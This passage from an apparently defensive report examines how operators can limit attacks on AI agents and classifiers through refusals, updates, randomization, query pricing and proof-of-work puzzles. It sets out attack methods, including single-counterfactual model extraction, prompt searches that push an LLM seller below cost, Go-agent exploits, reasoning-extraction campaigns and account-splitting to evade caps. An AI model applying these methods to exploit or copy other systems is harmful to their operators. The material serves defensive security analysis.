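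Gaikwad's headline figure is much larger, with counterfactuals cutting the number of queries by a factor of up to 200. That figure comes from two text-classification tasks and is relative to using labels for random inputs. Gaikwad also seems to calculate the ratios only from the query budgets tested. For the income task, the reported ratio is more than 25, but interpolating between budgets gives about 6 or 7.

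In another respect, the table greatly understates how much a counterfactual reveals. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to reveal a whole linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose a lender approves an application when

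3 × income + 4 × savings ≥ 25

in some suitable units. An applicant with zero income and zero savings asks for the nearest approved application, and the lender answers (3, 4). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the weights, 3 and 4. The answer also lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. One label then shows which side of the boundary means yes. The method works just as well with 68 inputs as with two.

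Gaikwad's classifiers were linear, and the counterfactuals were nearest points of this kind. An attacker who knew this could have copied the income model with one counterfactual and one label. Gaikwad's attacker needed hundreds because it fed the answers into a general training procedure.

The lender can make its explanations leak less by measuring distance differently. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of the changes to each input, Otto and colleagues' method normally needs one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or 69 for the income task. Robust counterfactuals, which still hold if the applicant's details shift slightly, double that number because each needs a label as well. These are upper limits, and a better attack might need fewer. Applicants still get a usable explanation, which matters because banking and data-protection rules often push lenders towards models that people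 can understand.

### Refusing some queries

An operator might also refuse a random share α of queries. The attacker then needs to send 1/(1 − α) times as many queries to get the same number of answers. Refusing 30% of queries therefore adds only 43% to the attacker's total, while honest users lose 30% of their answers.

Refusing only borderline cases hinders attackers who already know how a classifier works but helps those still trying to learn it. An attacker who knows how a fraud filter works wants to find a transaction that barely passes, and refusals near the boundary prevent this. An attacker still studying the filter learns from each refusal that the boundary is close. Gaikwad proves that, in the hardest cases, the number of queries needed to copy a classifier to within an error ε grows with 1/ε when refusals are random, but only with log(1/ε) when they are confined to a narrow band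 of borderline cases. For linear classifiers on well-behaved data, the two refusal rules are about equally easy to learn from.

In Gaikwad's simulations, an attacker who knew the boundary always succeeded within 50 queries under random refusals and never did under borderline refusals. This confirms the logic of borderline refusals, but Gaikwad set the refusal band wide enough to cover about 90% of the test inputs, and no operator could turn away that share of its customers.

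### How much of this applies to agents

A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, but an agent chooses among many actions in a long series of situations, so one answer can't reveal the agent's whole policy. Gaikwad leaves open even the case of classifiers with more than two possible answers. The results apply most directly to simple filters around an agent, such as one that accepts or rejects a message before the agent reads it.

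Fuller answers from the agent itself still generally help the attacker, although the size of the effect varies widely. The Go exploiter relied heavily on KataGo's move probabilities, while the automated search for prompt injections did slightly worse when given a filter's scores.

Language-model companies have also started to withhold a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful than the full text for training a copy. The summary also makes it harder for developers to see why the model went wrong.

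Withholding information also has to work almost every time. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tested different ways to extract the full reasoning, using over 12,000 requests. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A cap on requests would have helped more during testing, when the laboratory didn't yet know which ones worked.

### Updating the agent

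Even when an update stops an exploit, the attacker can often adapt it instead of starting again. If the operator updates every U days and adapting takes t days, the attacker has a working exploit for a share

1 − t/U

of the time, as long as t is less than U. With monthly updates, an attacker who needs 21 days has a working exploit 30% of the time. One who needs only 2 days has it 93% of the time. The shorter time is realistic, because the attack on KataGo's May 2024 network needed only 8% as much new computing as the whole series of attacks that led to it.

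How the operator updates an agent matters as much as how often. OpenAI changed OpenAI Five more than twenty times in ten months, partly because the game itself kept changing. Each time, it built the new version to behave as much like the old one as possible and then continued training. OpenAI estimated that starting from scratch after every change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. Continuing is much faster, but an exploit for the old version will probably still work on the day the new one appears.

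Retraining from scratch changes the agent more. OpenAI later did this once, taking two months, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the old one. The new agent was a better player, but that doesn't show it was harder to exploit. Go programs that were trained separately still shared a weakness.

A narrow patch can stop an exploit with little loss of strength. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, which completely stopped the passing exploit. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both searched 2,048 steps.

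Updates don't discourage someone who wants to copy the agent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Updates may disrupt honest users more than attackers, because honest users have to check that their software still works with the new version.

### Randomizing the agent

An agent can also vary its moves so that a learned sequence stops working, but it may then win less against weak opponents. How much less depends on the game. The rock-paper-scissors player from the start of this report, which plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, loses 0.3 points a round to an exploiter. Playing each move a third of the time reduces that loss to zero, but it also gives up the 0.2 points a round that the old strategy earned from an opponent who always played scissors.

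In Go, both players see the whole board, so perfect play never requires randomness, and moving away from the best move can only hurt. Suppose an agent plays 135 moves a game and picks a slightly worse move 5% of the time, lowering its chance of winning by one percentage point each time. It would make about seven such moves a game, and its win rate would fall by about seven points. But an exploit that depends on 40 exact replies from the agent would then work in only 13% of games (0.95⁴⁰).

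Randomizing the agent's replies may not protect it for long. If the probabilities stay constant, an attacker can train against the randomized version and learn to handle its different replies. The added noise mainly slows attackers who have only a small advantage.

An operator can avoid having an agent make deliberately bad moves by choosing at random between two separately trained agents for each game. If an exploit wins 97% of games against one and 5% against the other, it wins 51% overall. The operator has to train and maintain both agents, and ordinary users get the average of their strengths. The method fails if both agents have the same weakness, or if the attacker trains against both and can tell from the first few moves which one is playing.

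### What to check, and in what order

A defender can work through the limits in this order, starting with the checks that could make the others pointless:

1. Find out whether an outsider can get a copy of the agent, a close relative of it or a large archive of its games. If so, a cap on queries may protect very little.
2. Estimate the smallest budget that any known method needs, including a prompt search and a quick test of exploits from other agents.
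3. Convert that budget into accounts and days, and have a tester find out how many accounts one person can really open.
4. Compare the proposed cap with honest use. If the busiest customers need more than the cap allows, an identity check for heavy users may do less harm than a lower cap for everyone.
5. Remove outputs that honest users don't need, starting with full probabilities and exact explanations from simple filters.
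6. Before each update, run known exploits against the new version and let them continue training.
7. Consider randomizing only after measuring how much it weakens the agent against ordinary opponents.

A limit is binding if it forces the attacker to do less than they otherwise would. Several signs suggest that it isn't:

- Accounts banned for an attack turn out to have stayed far below the cap.
- The same kind of traffic returns soon after a ban.
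- A test attack on a private copy succeeds about as often with the cap as without it.
- An old exploit still wins on the day of an update.
- A new exploit appears although no group of accounts used enough queries to train it, which suggests that the attacker learned it somewhere else.

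## Charging for queries, and when an attack still pays

A price works differently from a cap. The attacker can buy as many queries as they like, but has no financial reason to if the exploit would earn less than it costs to find. An attack pays when

N × v > c × Q + K

Here N is the number of times the attacker can profit from the exploit before the operator fixes the weakness, v is the gain from each use, Q is the number of queries spent in training, c is the price per query, and K is the cost of computing and labor. The break-even price, above which the attack loses money, is therefore

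c = (N × v − K) / Q

In the examples below, a query means one complete episode, so c is a price per game or negotiation.

An operator can estimate v by attacking a private copy of the agent, and can estimate N from the number of episodes an attacker could complete before someone noticed the losses and fixed the flaw. K is harder to estimate because some attackers work for free. Setting K to zero gives a price high enough to deter them too.

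### A game agent that takes a million games to exploit

Suppose a website lets people play a Go agent for money. Wang and colleagues' cyclic exploit took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days to train. Assume that:

- the attacker wins 5,000 games before the operator fixes the flaw (N)
- each win earns $20 (v)
- training takes a million games, with no money at stake (Q)
- computing costs $22,000, at an assumed $10 per GPU-day, and labor costs $28,000 (K)

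The break-even price is

($100,000 − $50,000) / 1,000,000 = $0.05 a game

At 5 cents a game, someone who plays three games a day would pay about $4.50 a month. If the attacker's computing and labor were free, the break-even price would only rise to 10 cents. Pricing looks promising here because even a small fee adds up for an attacker who plays a million games.

### A negotiator that takes thousands of games to exploit

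Wang and colleagues' bargaining study, *Profit is the Red Team*, includes a game in which a language model rents out computing, as a company might use one to do. The buyer wants an H100 graphics chip for a day. The rental is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40 to provide. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, the search for better prompts raised the buyer's average profit from $17.85 to $36.75, a gain of about $19 per negotiation.

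For training, take the 9,600 games after which Piche and colleagues' exploiter began to beat GPT-5 nano. The full training run used about 56 hours on one H100, or about $170 at an assumed $3 an hour. Adding $5,000 for labor makes K about $5,200. If the attacker completes 1,000 negotiations before the operator fixes the flaw, the break-even price is

($19,000 − $5,200) / 9,600 = $1.44 a negotiation

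This estimate is rough because it combines the gain from one experiment with the training budget from another. The break-even price is still nearly 30 times the one for Go, although the exploit earns only about a fifth as much.

Current models cost well under $1.44 per negotiation. The table assumes that the target writes 20 replies per negotiation, as in Piche and colleagues' experiment, and that it reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each reply. The prices for GPT-6 Luna come from OpenAI, and those for the newer models come from two pages on a price-tracking site, *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

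| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | One game | 9,600 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.008 | $77 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.16 | $1,536 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.64 | $6,144 |

Piche and colleagues' $300 run against GPT-5 nano cost at most about 3 cents a game, which falls within this range.

When a customer haggles with a company's agent, the company normally pays these bills, so an attacker pays nothing unless the company charges for negotiations. The model's price still matters, because an attacker who guesses which model the company uses can give that model similar instructions and practice on it instead. If the company charged $1.44 a negotiation, practicing on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about a ninth as much. If the model is open, the attacker can run it on their own hardware without paying anyone for queries.

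Model prices also tend to favor heavy use. GPT-6.2 Sol costs only $0.10 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, which helps an attacker who repeats the same instructions thousands of times. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list takes 40% off requests that can wait up to eight hours. That discount is less useful for training an exploiter, because each reply in a game depends on the one before. Even if all 64 games in a training step ran at once, 150 steps of 20 replies could take up to 1,000 days. The discount would suit an attacker collecting separate answers to train a surrogate.

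### What changes the break-even price

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Go agent | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | $1.44 |
| Training takes a tenth as many episodes | $0.50 | $14.38 |
| Five attackers share the exploit, each using it N times | $0.45 | $9.35 |
| The attacker loses an average of $1 per training episode | Unprofitable even if queries are free | $0.44 |
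| The operator fixes the flaw after a quarter as many uses | Unprofitable even if queries are free | Unprofitable even if queries are free |

A tenfold drop in Q is realistic. KataGo's passing exploit took 91,800 games and very little computing, so its break-even price would be 78 cents with the same $28,000 for labor. An operator who set the price at 5 cents after studying the cyclic exploit would not have deterred the passing exploit. A prompt search against the negotiator might need only about a thousand episodes, and a fee high enough to deter it would take about four fifths of the $17.85 that an ordinary buyer makes.

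Later attacks can also be cheaper than the first. The attack on KataGo's May 2024 network took 293 additional GPU-days. If it played at the same rate as the original attack, it used about 130,000 games, which gives a break-even price of 52 cents per game. The price needed to deter attackers would then have risen tenfold after the patches, even though they made the original exploit useless.

Sharing an exploit helps attackers only if it increases the total number of profitable uses. If the operator takes a month to fix the flaw whatever happens, five attackers can together use it five times as often as one. If the operator instead reacts after losing a certain amount, the five attackers reach that amount sooner and split the same total gain.

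The last row suggests that fixing a flaw quickly can protect an agent better than any reasonable query price. A limit on losses can also help by reducing v. When GPT-OSS-120B was the seller, the attacker's average profit rose from $29.10 to $60.26, which means the model was renting out the chip for about $20, half its cost. Software that rejected any price below $40 would have cut the attacker's gain from $31 to at most $11. But the rule would help GPT-5.2 much less, because its average price under attack was still about $43, assuming every negotiation ended in a deal.

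### Losing real stakes while learning

An exploiter usually performs badly at first, so playing for money during training can cost far more than any query fee. If the attacker loses an average of s per training episode, the break-even price becomes

c = (N × v − K) / Q − s

The attack on the Go agent is profitable only if s is below 5 cents. Even at stakes of $1 a game, an exploiter that won a tenth of its training games would lose an average of 80 cents a game, or about $800,000 in total. An honest player who is evenly matched with the agent would break even on average when playing for stakes, but would have to pay a fee every time. However, few people are evenly matched with a superhuman Go program, and an attacker can avoid the stakes if the operator offers free practice games against the same agent.

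A buyer can usually walk away from a negotiation, so negotiating doesn't automatically put money at risk. An operator could change that by making agreements binding. Suppose half of the 9,600 training negotiations end in a purchase, and the attacker resells each item at a $5 loss. That adds $24,000 to the attacker's costs, more than the exploit earns. A prompt search with a thousand episodes would lose only $2,500 at the same rate and would still be profitable.

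These estimates may be too high because a partly trained exploiter can start making money before training ends. An attacker could use those profits to pay for the rest of the training.

### Flat prices, rising prices and deposits

An operator can charge a flat fee, raise the price for heavy users, or take a deposit that misbehaving accounts forfeit. The table compares these options for the negotiator, assuming that the attacker completes all 9,600 training negotiations in a month and that the operator catches half of the attacker's accounts under the deposit scheme. The deposit costs honest users the 5% annual interest they could have earned on it.

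| Charge | Attacker with one account | Attacker with 96 accounts | Buyer who negotiates once a month | Broker who negotiates 1,000 times a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.44 per negotiation | $13,824 | $13,824 | $1.44 | $1,440 |
| First 100 a month free, then $5 each | $47,500 | Nothing | Nothing | $4,500 |
| $300 deposit per account | $150 on average | $14,400 on average | $1.25 | $1.25 |

A flat fee costs the attacker the same no matter how many accounts they use. It takes about 8% of an ordinary buyer's profit on a deal, and buyers whose negotiations fail also pay it.

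Prices that rise with use spare occasional users, but they only work if extra accounts are hard to get. An attacker who can buy accounts for $10, each with 100 free negotiations, pays 10 cents per negotiation. An account would have to cost $144 to match the fee of $1.44 per negotiation. With five free negotiations instead of 100, it would only have to cost $7.20.

Deposits have the opposite weakness, since they discourage using many accounts but not heavy use of one. If an operator combined the two, the cheapest way to finish training in a month would be to use 96 accounts and lose an average of $14,400 in deposits, slightly more than the $13,800 the attacker could afford. The attacker could instead use ten accounts for nearly ten months and stay within the free allowance, but that would give the operator more time to find the flaw.

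A deposit also requires a fair way to decide who forfeits it. Many of an attacker's messages resemble ordinary bargaining, so an operator who kept the deposits of customers who made low offers would soon lose honest customers too.

### Computational puzzles set by suspicion

A service can also make users spend computing time on their queries. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested this as a defense against people copying image classifiers. Before users can read an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle, which gets harder if their queries look suspicious.

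To set the puzzle, the server sends the user's computer a piece of text. The computer tries different endings until a standard scrambling function, called a hash, turns the whole text into a number that begins with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check the answer with one hash.

To measure suspicion, the operator trains 50 or 250 models, depending on the task, and has them vote on each query. When the models disagree, the answer is likely to reveal more about the training data. The server keeps a running total for each user and compares it with an honest user's normal total after the same number of queries. The further a user's total is above normal, the harder their puzzles become.

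The table shows results on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Source of queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| MixMatch attack, using realistic images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
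| Knockoff attack, using images from another set | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| DataFree attack, using artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff attack take 174 times as long, while honest users waited about 23% longer. But MixMatch, the attack that produced the best copy, was hardly affected because its queries looked like an honest user's. MixMatch needs realistic images, which some attackers can't get.

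Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense. Choosing queries that looked less suspicious lowered the attacker's charges but usually made the copy less accurate. More generally, attackers make fewer of the queries that carry the highest charges. An attacker could also spread queries over many accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the charge for each query separately to prevent this, but they left testing the idea to future work.

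The increase in time costs the attacker little money. At an assumed 5 cents an hour for a processor core, the Knockoff attacker's 24 hours cost $1.20. To impose the negotiator's break-even price, puzzles would have to take about 29 hours of computing per negotiation. To impose the Go agent's price of 5 cents, they would have to take an hour per game, and an honest player with a slow computer would wait longer than an attacker with a fast one. Puzzles can make bulk copying inconvenient, but they can't realistically deter someone who expects to earn thousands of dollars.

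An operator would also need a different measure of suspicion for an agent. In Go, this could be the disagreement among several programs voting on each move, which might increase in the strange positions an exploiter creates. But if the programs shared a blind spot, they could confidently agree on the wrong move.

### When charging is worthwhile

Pricing works best against attacks that earn little. If the negotiator's operator fixed the flaw after 300 uses instead of 1,000, the break-even price would fall to about 5 cents. Charging users the 16 cents that GPT-6.2 Sol costs per game would then be enough to deter the attack.

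Pricing can also delay an attack long enough for a patch, provided the operator uses the delay to look for flaws. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have an advantage in finding them because they can see inside their own agent, while most attackers can't. The fix may be as simple as the few prompt rules that Wang and colleagues added to their bargaining agents.

For a more complicated agent, a fix can take much longer. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train KataGo rose from 21,681 GPU-days for the network in the original attack to 41,511 for the May 2024 network. Most of the increase went into ordinary training that also made KataGo stronger, so it doesn't measure the computing needed for the patch alone, but it gives an idea of how long developers may have to keep training while attackers adapt.

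Honest users bear the main cost of charging. At $1.44 per negotiation, a broker who negotiates 1,000 times a month would have paid more after ten months than an attacker, who pays for training only once. If the company handles 100,000 honest negotiations a month, the fee costs its customers $144,000 a month to prevent an attack that would earn $19,000 in total. The company could accept the occasional loss, or spend part of that amount on finding flaws and detecting losses sooner.

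Charging for training queries does nothing against an exploit that already works, since Q is then zero. An attacker may not need to train against the target model either. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained negotiator with 30 billion parameters also did well against stronger models it had never faced. This may reflect general bargaining skill rather than a flaw in any one model, but the attacker still makes money without paying the target's operator for practice. The operator could deter such an attacker only by charging about as much per negotiation as each use of the exploit earns. In this example that is $19, more than an ordinary buyer makes from the deal.
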